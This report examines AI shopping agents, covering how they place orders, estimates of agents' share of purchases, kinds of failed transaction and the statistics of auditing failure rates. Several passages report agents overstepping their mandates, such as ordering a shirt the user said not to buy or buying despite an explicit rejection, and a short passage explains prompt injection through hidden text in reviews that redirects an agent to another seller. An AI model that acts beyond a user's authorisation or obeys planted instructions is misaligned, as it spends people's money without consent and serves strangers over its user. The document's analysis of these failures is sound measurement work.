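# How Often AI Agents Fail When They Buy Things for People, and Why Controlled Tests Cannot Yet Tell Us

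## How AI agents buy things for people

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that helps with a purchase on a person's behalf. Some agents only search and compare, while others also fill the basket, enter the address and card details, and place the order. Both kinds are *delegated agents*. An agent's *mandate* is what the user has authorised it to do, including which item to buy, the maximum price, which sellers to use and the deadline.

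AI agents only recently began completing purchases. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) covered a June 2026 panel where Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, said customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security protocols, a lack of standards and retailers that blocked outside agents. By Black Friday that November, agents from Meta, xAI and OpenAI were placing orders at online shops.

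### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a 27-inch monitor for under $250, from a shop that accepts returns, with delivery by Friday. This instruction, called the mandate, is incomplete. She hasn't said whether she would accept a refurbished model or whether the $250 includes delivery, so the agent can either ask her or guess.

It then searches, usually on its own, by reading product pages, reviews and comparison sites. The model processes this text along with her instruction and has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody plants text in a page or review, such as an order to pick a particular seller, to make the agent treat it as an instruction. If the agent obeys, what it does is called an injected action. Companies look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems attack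 a product with its owner's permission to find out how it fails.

The agent may then narrow the list to one monitor itself, or show her a few and wait for her to choose. Filling the basket involves many small decisions, such as the exact variant, the delivery speed and whether to untick the extended warranty.

Agents differ most in how they confirm a purchase. Some ask the user for approval, while others go ahead under a rule the user set earlier, such as a spending cap. People seem to prefer being asked. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, 56% would let an agent search and compare, 44% would let it start a purchase that they then approve, 35% would give it their saved payment details, and only 6% would give it full autonomy.

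In the same survey, 61% of consumers were ready to let an agent order by itself if the right safeguards and benefits were in place. But Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that completes and pays for a purchase autonomously, even within preset limits. Geography probably explains some of the gap, since 31% of American respondents in the Visa-backed survey would never allow autonomous ordering, against 9% in the Emirates. Wording also explains some of it, because accepting an automatic order under one favourable condition is easier than feeling comfortable with the whole idea. Neither survey measures how carefully people look before they press "approve". They normally approve a summary written by the agent, so if the agent mistook a refurbished monitor for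 a new one, the summary may well repeat the mistake.

At payment, the agent enters a saved card number or passes the shop a token, a stand-in number with restricted uses. The shopper's bank may interrupt the payment by sending a code to her phone, which brings her back into the process even if the agent's designers did not plan for it.

Nobody can compare the monitor with what she wanted until it arrives. She can then keep it, return it (46% in the Visa-backed survey would let an agent start a return) or complain to her bank. A complaint can lead to a chargeback, which reverses the card payment at the merchant's expense. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence, but if it fails, it loses the money and often the goods as well. Many people won't bother to return a $12 phone case or complain to their bank about it.

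### Kinds of shopping agent

Agents reach the checkout in different ways, and the method affects how much text unrelated to the purchase an agent reads and what record it leaves.

An agent that drives a browser uses the shop's ordinary pages. It clicks, fills in forms and pays much as a person would, so the shop doesn't have to build anything special and may not know that the customer is an agent. Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent all work this way, according to *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page by Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online merchants. The page counts orders that agents placed with merchants in Forter's network. BFCM stands for the shopping days Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

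When checkout happens inside a chat assistant, the assistant and the shop instead exchange structured messages under a shared protocol, with set fields for details such as the item, price and payment. This should make misreading less likely at checkout, though the assistant may still read open web text when it searches for products. Two such protocols are the Agentic Commerce Protocol, built by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol.

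OpenAI took this route in September 2025 when it launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, first for Etsy sellers, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow, according to the State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*. By the following June, Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a
 competing maker of shopping agents, Wizard Commerce, told the panel Kahn covered that OpenAI had moved away from the feature and that early retail partners such as Walmart had pulled out. People still bought through ChatGPT after that. Forter attributes 18% of the agent orders it saw in the last week of November 2026 to ChatGPT and lists them as protocol checkouts. Other companies have kept developing this route too. Mastercard announced at the NRF 2026 retail trade show that it would bring its Agent Pay service to Microsoft's Copilot Checkout and join Google on its protocol.

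A buyer's agent can also deal with a seller's agent, which might quote a price, propose a substitute or haggle. The buyer's agent is then reading text from a system that works for the seller. Forter's figures divide all the agent orders it counts between store pages and protocols, so purchases from a seller's agent are either very rare on its network or counted in those two categories.

The share of agent orders on Forter's network placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November. Meta introduced Muse between those weeks, and in the later week Muse placed 53% of agent orders and Grok placed 19%. A failure rate measured in early September would have covered mostly protocol checkouts, so it would have been out of date by late November.

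Retailers also differ on which agents they let in. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), a report from the payments-news outlet PYMNTS. In November, Walmart let its customers use Muse to find Black Friday deals through its own Agent Gateway, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). The shops where agents buy are therefore not a representative sample of all shops.

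### Who sees what

Each party to the purchase holds a different piece of it. The details vary by product and contract, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her instruction, the agent's summary, the card statement, the goods | Most of the pages the agent read and the options it rejected |
| Agent provider | The conversation, the pages the agent read, its clicks | Whether the goods were right, unless the user comes back to complain |
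| Merchant | The order, the address, any return | The user's instruction, and often whether an agent placed the order |
| Card network | Merchant, amount, time, card or token, formal disputes | The instruction and, for most consumer purchases, the item |
| Card-issuing bank | The same payment data, plus the cardholder's complaints | The instruction and, usually, the item |

Cardholders go to their bank when a purchase goes wrong, but the bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the cardholder authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A $249 payment to an electronics shop looks the same to the bank whether the monitor was new or refurbished, and whether or not the cardholder asked for a monitor. Some payment schemes now try to include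 a record of the cardholder's consent with the payment.

The agent provider has the most complete record of a purchase because it holds the mandate and the log of what the agent did, but it doesn't see what was delivered. To establish that a purchase went wrong, someone usually has to combine the provider's records with the merchant's or with the user's own judgment, and it isn't clear who should do this. Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya told the panel in Kahn's report that liability is "wide open right now" and that companies are negotiating it one by one.

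### How many purchases agents complete

Most of the large numbers in circulation measure something other than purchases made by agents. Adobe reports in *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from the year before, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But Adobe measures this traffic by counting consumers who click on a link, so the figures show that an assistant sent people to a shop and do not show that an agent bought anything.

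"Influence" is an even looser measure, covering sales where AI helped somebody decide. The software company Salesforce credited AI and agents with influencing $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in global online sales over the 2025 holidays, about 20%, according to the State of AI Report. The report adds that agents completed far fewer purchases, and that no major retailer had published separate figures for these. Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for Cyber Week 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). That is more than the $48.6 billion that Adobe counted for *all* American online spending from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, so the two companies must define the market differently.

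Forter has the most detailed data on purchases that agents complete. It counts only orders that agents placed themselves, and it saw 197 times as many over Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. This increase is less informative than it looks because agents placed almost no orders in the earlier period. Forter can also count only the agents it recognises, and it has an interest in merchants taking agent fraud seriously. Its figures on order size are more useful here. The average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, and one in ten agent orders exceeded $500 over the 90 days to 29 November.

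Two estimates of AI agents' share of online orders, both published in early December, differ by a factor of roughly 25. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026), a commentary on American Black Friday spending from a Chinese business site, puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value, and its summary credits the data to Forter. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts them at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

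The Huxiu article also reports that agent orders are more than twice as large as ordinary ones. If that holds across the same set of orders, agents' 0.4% of transactions should make up nearly 0.9% of the value, but the article reports 0.2%. The numbers presumably come from different groups of merchants or different periods.

Adobe put American online spending on Black Friday at $13.1 billion. At Forter's average of $98 an order, that is about 134 million orders. Agents would have placed some 22,000 of them by Manic's ratio, or over 500,000 by Huxiu's. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the calculation combines a national total with one company's global average. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that agents placed well under one per cent of orders.

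Merchants can't easily trace AI agents' purchases in their own records. Only 23% of those in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey could clearly identify AI-driven traffic. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* (October 2026) found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those that sell through their own sites or apps could consistently follow an AI-driven visit to a completed purchase. One reason, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), is that a shopper can discover a retailer through an agent and then complete the purchase somewhere else.

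AI agents complete a small share of online purchases, but that is probably still tens of thousands or more on a busy day. The orders are worth more than twice the usual amount, and agents often place them through agent products that are only months old. What share of these completed purchases go wrong?

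## What counts as a failed transaction

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a monitor and receives a refurbished one. She may call that a failure, while the agent's maker may reply that she never asked for a new one, and her bank may see only an ordinary payment. All three could calculate different failure rates from the same orders.

### Kinds of failure

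The examples below reuse her request for a 27-inch monitor under $250.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task not completed | The agent gives up or gets stuck, and no order goes through | The shop's checkout blocks the agent |
| Mis-purchase | An order goes through that departs from the mandate or from what the user would have accepted, with no attacker involved | The agent orders a refurbished monitor that she would have refused |
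| Mandate exceeded | The agent breaks a limit the user set, or takes a step she did not authorise | She asks for a comparison, and the agent buys one of the monitors |
| Injected action | The agent obeys an instruction that a stranger planted in something it read | Hidden text in a review sends the agent to another seller |
| Scam that would also fool a person | A seller deceives the agent in a way that would have deceived a careful human | A convincing fake shop takes the money and sends nothing |
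| Merchant error | The agent orders correctly and the shop makes the mistake | The shop sends a 24-inch monitor |
| Near miss | Someone stops one of these failures at a confirmation step | She spots "refurbished" in the summary and cancels |

Tests of shopping agents often count unfinished tasks and wrong purchases together, although an unfinished task usually wastes only some of the shopper's time. An agent that scores 70% on such a test may therefore buy the wrong thing less than 30% of the time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines failure more carefully, leaving out cases where the agent simply lacked the ability to do the job. It sorts complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents into 23 kinds of failure.

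Sorting failures by cause helps engineers fix the agent, but an incident rate has to count outcomes. *Shopping Companion* (2026), a simulated shopping test, sorted 69 failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 by cause. In 27 of them (39%), the agent claimed that a product had a feature, such as being "pet-safe", without confirming it on the product page. In nine others, it named several products when the task called for one. In a real purchase, the unconfirmed feature could easily lead to buying the wrong product, while the extra products might only give the shopper a longer list to choose from.

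Mis-purchases and exceeded mandates overlap, since an agent that pays $290 for the monitor has done both. But an agent can also exceed its mandate while picking a good product. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses the term "delegation regret" for the usual reaction, in which participants generally rated the agent's output as successful but disliked that it had acted without their authorisation. A record of each purchase should therefore state separately whether the item was right and whether the agent had permission to buy it.

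Without that separation, the numbers are hard to interpret. *ShopSimulator* (2026) found that nearly 80% of the errors Claude 4 Sonnet made at the "buy" step were purchases made without confirming details or despite the user's explicit rejection. A purchase made without confirmation might still be the right item, but buying after the user has said no exceeds the mandate whatever the item is.

A wrong item also counts as a mis-purchase when the user approved it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a Google-backed system for recording consent to agents' purchases, distinguishes two kinds of "mispick". In one, the agent puts blue shoes in the basket instead of red and the user approves the basket without noticing. In the other, the agent buys something on its own that violates the user's signed instruction. The distinction matters for deciding who pays, because the user's signed approval of the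 blue shoes is evidence against her. A failure rate should include both kinds, because leaving out approved mistakes would reward agents for writing summaries that people skim.

Injected actions and ordinary scams both involve someone hostile, but they differ in whether a careful person on the same page could also have been harmed. Hidden text that orders an agent to switch sellers would not affect a person, but a convincing fake shop might take a person's money too. Neither label fits well if an agent falls for a fake shop that most people would have spotted and nobody planted an instruction. It is probably best to record this case as a scam and note that a person would likely have avoided it, because the failure shows a weakness in the agent.

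Merchant errors are hard to distinguish from agent errors. Sonbuchner (2021), in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, gives the example of a shop that accidentally charges a card twice. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine an agent that maxes out a card on duplicate Xbox orders. Two identical charges on a statement could come from either error, and only the order log would show which. Incomplete product pages also make fault hard to assign. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' readiness for agents, tests whether a merchant's own statements are enough to determine if an offer meets the buyer's mandate. If the monitor's page omitted that it was refurbished, the merchant is at least partly to blame, though a cautious agent might have asked or gone elsewhere. Assigning blame requires a copy of the page as the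 agent read it, because the shop may have corrected it since.

Near misses don't belong in a rate of completed failures, but they are worth recording because they show what might happen without the confirmation step. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) mentions an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets from a restaurant. Kitchen staff can easily catch that mistake, but if another AI agent ran the kitchen, the customer might be charged for it. Agents can also ask for confirmation too often. Mittal and colleagues count asking for unnecessary permission as a failure, but the people they surveyed rated it among the least serious.

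### Three ways to judge a purchase

By the simplest standard, a transaction fails if the purchase doesn't match the user's literal instruction. If the user asked for a 27-inch monitor under $250, anyone with the instruction and the receipt can check whether the agent bought one, and two checkers will usually agree. American Express plans to use something close to this standard. In *The next generation of commerce*, the company says its protection will cover purchases that deviate from an intent the cardholder has authenticated, but may exclude claims where the intent is subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

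A purchase can match the literal instruction and still be useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight. The booking meets every condition the user gave but leaves her only one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She didn't ask for enough time to make the connection because people take that for granted.

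The second standard is informed acceptance. A transaction fails by this standard if the user would have rejected it after seeing the item, the full price, the seller and the return terms just before payment. The agent hasn't failed if she changes her mind a week later or the price drops the next day.

Under informed acceptance, the impossible connection is a failure, but this standard takes a lot of work to measure, and no single set of right answers fits everyone. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had fifteen people play shoppers and decide how far an agent could go across 270 possible purchases, choosing from "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". The participants' answers varied sharply with the quality of the product information, the price, the urgency and whether the purchase could be reversed.

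The raters also disagreed with one another, but individual raters were fairly consistent. A simple model given 30 to 40 of one rater's answers predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79. This suggests an auditor should ask the actual user where possible, since a stranger would judge by their own tolerance for risk. However, the raters were role-playing from a profile and had no money at stake.

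The third standard is legal authorisation, or whether the payment counts as the user's own. It is much more lenient. For electronic transfers from American consumers' accounts, Goodwin explains, the law presumes authorisation once a consumer has handed over her credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. Monica Eaton, who runs the dispute company Chargebacks911, told ChannelX (2026) that besides fraud, merchant error and buyer's remorse, agents add a "fourth scenario" in which a purchase is technically authorised but doesn't match what the customer expected. Her company has a commercial interest in new kinds of dispute, but mis-purchases don't fit any of the older categories.

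### Hard cases

An agent might buy something the user already owns, as happened with a snowboard in Project Deal, a small trial with real money. The purchase matches the literal instruction and the payment is probably authorised, but most people would have refused a second snowboard if reminded that they had one. The agent is to blame if it could have known, for example because it had access to the user's order history and should have checked it. Even if it had no way of knowing, the purchase is still a failure for the user, so the record needs a separate entry for fault.

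An agent can also overpay without anyone noticing. It might pay $240 for the monitor while another acceptable shop has the same model for $205. It stayed under the limit and she is happy with the monitor, so no complaint or return will reveal the loss. Under informed acceptance this is a failure, at least if the cheaper offer was easy to find and just as good. But people don't check every shop either, and counting every overpayment would make nearly all purchases failures. Researchers would have to choose a threshold in advance, say 5% of the price, and compare offers from the time of the order.

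When instructions are vague, an auditor can check almost nothing against the literal standard. If a customer asks for "a really nice present for my brother, under $60", only the price is checkable. The auditor can still ask whether she would have approved the present if she had seen it first, though by then she may already know how her brother reacted. It would be better to report vague and precise requests separately than to leave the vague ones out. American Express may leave them out for its claims, which is reasonable for insurance, but doing so here would restrict the failure rate to the requests that are easiest to get right.

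A sponsored listing can steer the agent's choice without breaking any rule. Paying for a higher position in search results is ordinary advertising, and it becomes prompt injection only if the listing contains text meant to instruct the agent. A researcher could remove the sponsored placement and compare the agent's new pick with the monitor it originally chose. If the two are about equally good, little has gone wrong. If the agent's own provider took money for the placement without telling the buyer, she lacked a fact she needed for informed acceptance. People click on sponsored listings too, so only steering beyond what a person would experience counts against the agent.

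Finally, a user may keep the wrong item. For example, she may have wanted a black monitor but keep a grey one because returning it is too much trouble. Stern and Greenwood note that a customer who could correct an error and chooses not to has arguably adopted the purchase. That may settle whether the contract binds her, but it is a poor rule for counting failures because it would make agents look better wherever returns are inconvenient. The order should count as a mis-purchase if she would have refused it at the time, with a note that she kept the item.

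Informed acceptance should be the main standard because it comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether an agent bought the right thing. Studies should also report whether the purchase matched the literal instruction, since that check is easy to run and repeat. Legal authorisation is a separate issue that concerns who bears the loss.

### The choice of denominator

In an invented example, 1,000 people give an agent 10,000 tasks over a month. It completes 5,000 purchases worth $250,000. Of these, 60 are mis-purchases, which are worth $6,000 in total and affect 55 people.

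| Denominator | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 ÷ 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Completed purchases | 60 ÷ 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Value of purchases | $6,000 ÷ $250,000 | 2.4% |
| Users | 55 ÷ 1,000 | 5.5% |

The highest rate is about nine times the lowest, and all four are correct. A company that wanted to look good would report failures as a share of all tasks. It could lower that rate to 0.4% without fixing anything, by handling another 5,000 requests that only involved searching.

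The rate by value is twice the rate by purchase because the average wrong order cost $100 and the average order cost $50. In this example the agent does worse on expensive items, which a count of purchases alone would not show.

The share of users who have had a failed purchase depends heavily on the length of the observation period, so a per-user rate is nearly meaningless without a stated period. These users made five purchases each on average. If every purchase had an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, about 5.9% of people with five purchases would have had at least one go wrong (1 − 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.059). After fifty purchases each, about 45% would have, even with no change in the agent.

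The most sensible default is to measure mis-purchases as a share of completed purchases, because that rate estimates how likely a shopper's next order is to be wrong. Injected actions should be measured as a share of all tasks, since an agent can obey a planted instruction and leak an address without buying anything. Near misses should be measured as a share of all attempted purchases, including the ones somebody stopped.

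### Severity and reversibility

Failure rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. The 60 wrong orders could be 60 returnable items at $100 each, or 59 returnable items at $50 each and one non-refundable flight at $3,050. The total is $6,000 either way, so every rate in the table would be the same, but in the second case one traveller could not get $3,050 back.

The price isn't always a good measure of the harm. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. Even if the bookings are refundable, she might miss the conference or pay more for a last-minute room in Texas. A useful record would include the money the customer didn't get back, the time spent fixing the mistake and any losses that followed. It would also include whether the customer could cancel, return the item for free, return it for a fee or do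 none of these.

People's own reports of failures are not very reliable. Mittal and colleagues showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced agent users, who tended to think the more serious kinds of failure were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who had only imagined it. What they recalled unprompted was essentially uncorrelated with what they reported after seeing specific scenarios. Most participants worked in software or research, so shoppers may differ. But if the pattern holds for shopping, complaints will miss many of the worst failures, and a survey question such as "has your agent ever bought the wrong thing?" won't do much better. It would be safer to go through specific orders with the user and record the dollars and hours lost.

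### How often do people get it wrong?

People sometimes order the wrong size, misread delivery dates or buy cables that don't fit, so the natural comparison for an agent's 1.2% failure rate is a human shopper's error rate on similar purchases, judged by the same standard. An agent that makes fewer of these mistakes than its user would be an improvement even if it sometimes fails.

Return rates are a poor measure of failed transactions. American retailers expected customers to return 19.3% of online sales in 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *NRF* (2025), which covers research by the National Retail Federation. That figure is a share of sales value, not of transactions. It includes clothes that don't fit, gifts people don't like, and fraudulent returns, which NRF found make up 9% of all returns. It also leaves out mistaken purchases that people keep.

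A page on returns by Shopify, which makes software for online shops, comes closer. It cites a survey by the shopping site DealNews in which 11% of online shoppers had returned something because they ordered the wrong item. This is the share of shoppers who had ever done so, and we can't convert it to a rate per purchase without knowing how many orders they had placed. Multiplying it by the 19.3% to estimate that people get about 2% of orders wrong would be a mistake, because the 11% is not a share of returns.

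Merchants' mistakes are slightly better documented. In a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 10.4% of online shoppers reported receiving incorrect or damaged goods or services, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus records low rate of e-commerce complaints, Eurostat finds* (2026). The survey covered people who had bought something online in the previous three months, according to KiprInform's *Cyprus among EU countries with lowest share of reported online shopping problems* (2026). If we guess that each of them made three to ten purchases in that time, and assume that problems occurred at random, very roughly 1% to 4% of purchases would have had such a problem. This suggests that merchant errors could be as common as the mis-purchases in the invented example, so a study that blamed the agent for every wrong parcel could easily double the failure rate it reports.

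A proper baseline would need new data. Researchers could give people and agents the same mandates, or check random samples of both kinds of order with the buyers. They would have to match the purchases by type and price, since agents' orders tend to be larger. They would also have to decide which humans to compare agents with. Someone shopping for herself knows things she would never think to tell an agent, such as what is already in her cupboard. Comparing the agent with her shows whether she should delegate at all, while comparing it with a human assistant given the same short instruction shows whether the agent does the job well.

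## How many transactions must be checked to know a failure rate

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 completed purchases at random from an agent's records, asks each buyer whether she would have accepted the item, and finds 12 mis-purchases, an observed rate of 1.2%. Another random 1,000 from the same records might contain 7 or 18, so the true rate could be some way above or below 1.2%. The likely error depends mostly on how many failures the auditor finds, and when failures are rare, finding enough of them requires checking many purchases.

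### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. The usual "95%" means that if many auditors each drew a random sample and calculated an interval from it, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard formula for tests of language models. It starts with the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a failure rate p observed in n independent checks:

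standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 12 failures in 1,000 purchases, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%. An auditor who wants an interval half as wide needs four times as many purchases, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of purchases.

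This formula works badly when failures are few. For 2 failures in 1,000 transactions, it gives a range from −0.08% to 0.48%, and a failure rate can't be negative. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the American standards agency's engineering handbook, recommends the Wilson method, whose lower limit never falls below zero. For the same 2 failures, it gives a range from 0.05% to 0.73%. The upper limit is more than three times the observed rate of 0.2%.

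### When an audit finds no failures

An audit that finds nothing wrong still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each purchase has an independent probability p of failing, the chance that n purchases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 purchases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%.

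In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting zero complications from keyhole operations. They recommend it for samples larger than 30. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get through a test of that size without failing 59% of the time.

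Test results with no failures are still useful as evidence against fairly high failure rates. Kaur disagrees that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, pointing out that 299 trials without a failure make a 1% failure rate implausible. They provide very little evidence about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Researchers studying AI agents have run into this problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested a tool set to fail at random at various low rates, in batches of 50 trials. At the three lowest rates, all 90 batches recorded no failures. This was almost exactly the expected result, since even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an outcome with a true probability of 1 in 70 never occurred in 256 runs. Resampling the observed data, a common way to estimate uncertainty, gave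 an interval of zero width because the data contained no occurrences to resample. The Wilson interval reached 1.48% and so included the true value of 1.43%.

The n in 3/n counts only purchases that somebody checked well enough to notice a failure. A company that has processed a million agent orders and heard no complaints can't claim an upper limit of 3 in a million, because most of those buyers were never asked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar rule in drug regulators' guidance. For a side effect that never appeared in trials, the preferred estimate is 3/n, where n is the number of patients in the trials, rather than a frequency calculated from doctors' and patients' voluntary reports. The 3/n estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is.

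### Measuring a rate and comparing two

Showing that a failure rate is below some limit is much easier than measuring it. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of a count of x failures is about √x, so the 95% interval extends a fraction 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side. To get within 20% of the rate, an auditor needs 1.96/√x = 0.2, or about 96 failures. If the failure rate is p, finding that many takes about 96/p purchases.

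Comparing two rates takes large samples too. An agent's maker may want to know whether an update has halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The calculation has to allow for two mistakes, which are announcing an improvement that didn't happen and missing one that did. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of the former and a 20% chance of the latter. The remaining 80% is the study's *power*, its chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the number needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average:

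n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a drop in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the auditor would have to check about 47,000 purchases before the update and another 47,000 after it. The auditor would expect about 47 failures in the first group and 23 or 24 in the second. Chance alone would typically make the gap between these counts vary by about 8. The expected gap is nearly three times that, roughly what 80% power requires.

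| Failure rate | Clean checks needed to show the rate is lower | Checks to measure it within 20% | Checks per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million | 4.7 million |

If each check takes ten minutes, 96,000 checks would keep eight people busy for a year. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same precision would take 9.6 million checks, or a year's work for 800 people. By the lower of the two estimates of agents' share of orders, agents placed about 22,000 orders in the United States on Black Friday 2026. At that daily rate, they would need more than a year to place 9.6 million orders.

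Medical trials often compare much more common events. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that a trial needs 433 patients in each group to show repeat surgery falling from 10% to 5%. Showing that a rate of 0.1% had halved would take over a hundred times as many. Small differences also take many orders to detect. If people got 1.2% of their orders wrong and agents got 1.0% wrong, showing that agents were better would take about 43,000 orders from each group.

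Researchers can reduce these numbers in a laboratory by giving both versions of an agent the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and comparing results task by task removes that source of variation. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third. This is harder with real purchases, because a customer makes each purchase once, with one version of the agent.

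### The precedent from self-driving cars

Car makers faced the same problem with self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

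That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the crash rate was no higher than the reported human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and would need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies.

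One objection to this calculation is that it ignores what engineers already know about a car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message that a researcher sent to a mailing list in December 2025 after revisiting the problem with colleagues, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. That seems right, and it applies to shopping agents too, since their makers test them before release. Even so, the researcher concedes that strong claims "remain hard to prove", because the answer depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence deserved.

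Collecting enough purchases to measure a failure rate should be easier than collecting enough miles was for cars, because shopping agents can make millions of purchases without anybody building a fleet, and the failures people worry about are probably much more common than fatal crashes. But failed purchases are easier to miss. Somebody nearly always notices a fatal crash, whereas a buyer may never learn that her agent overpaid by $35. The main shortage will therefore be of purchases that somebody has checked.

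### Repeat customers and shared causes

All of these sample sizes assume independent purchases. Real purchases come in clusters. A customer who gives vague instructions will probably give them again, so her tenth order adds less information than an order from somebody new. Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of checked purchases per user, and ρ is how similar the outcomes of one user's purchases are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical outcomes). Dividing the total number of checked purchases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent purchases that would be about as informative.

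If 1,000 users make five purchases each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, and the 5,000 purchases give about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. If 100 users make 50 purchases each, the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is only about 850. Most published values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but those values come from quite different settings, so an auditor would have to estimate ρ for shopping from the audit data.

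Some customers also buy more than others. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version of the formula for clusters of unequal size, 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1), where cv is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean. If the 1,000 users still averaged five purchases but a few heavy users pushed cv up to 2, the design effect would rise from 1.4 to 3.4. The 5,000 purchases would then give only as much information as fewer than 1,500 independent ones.

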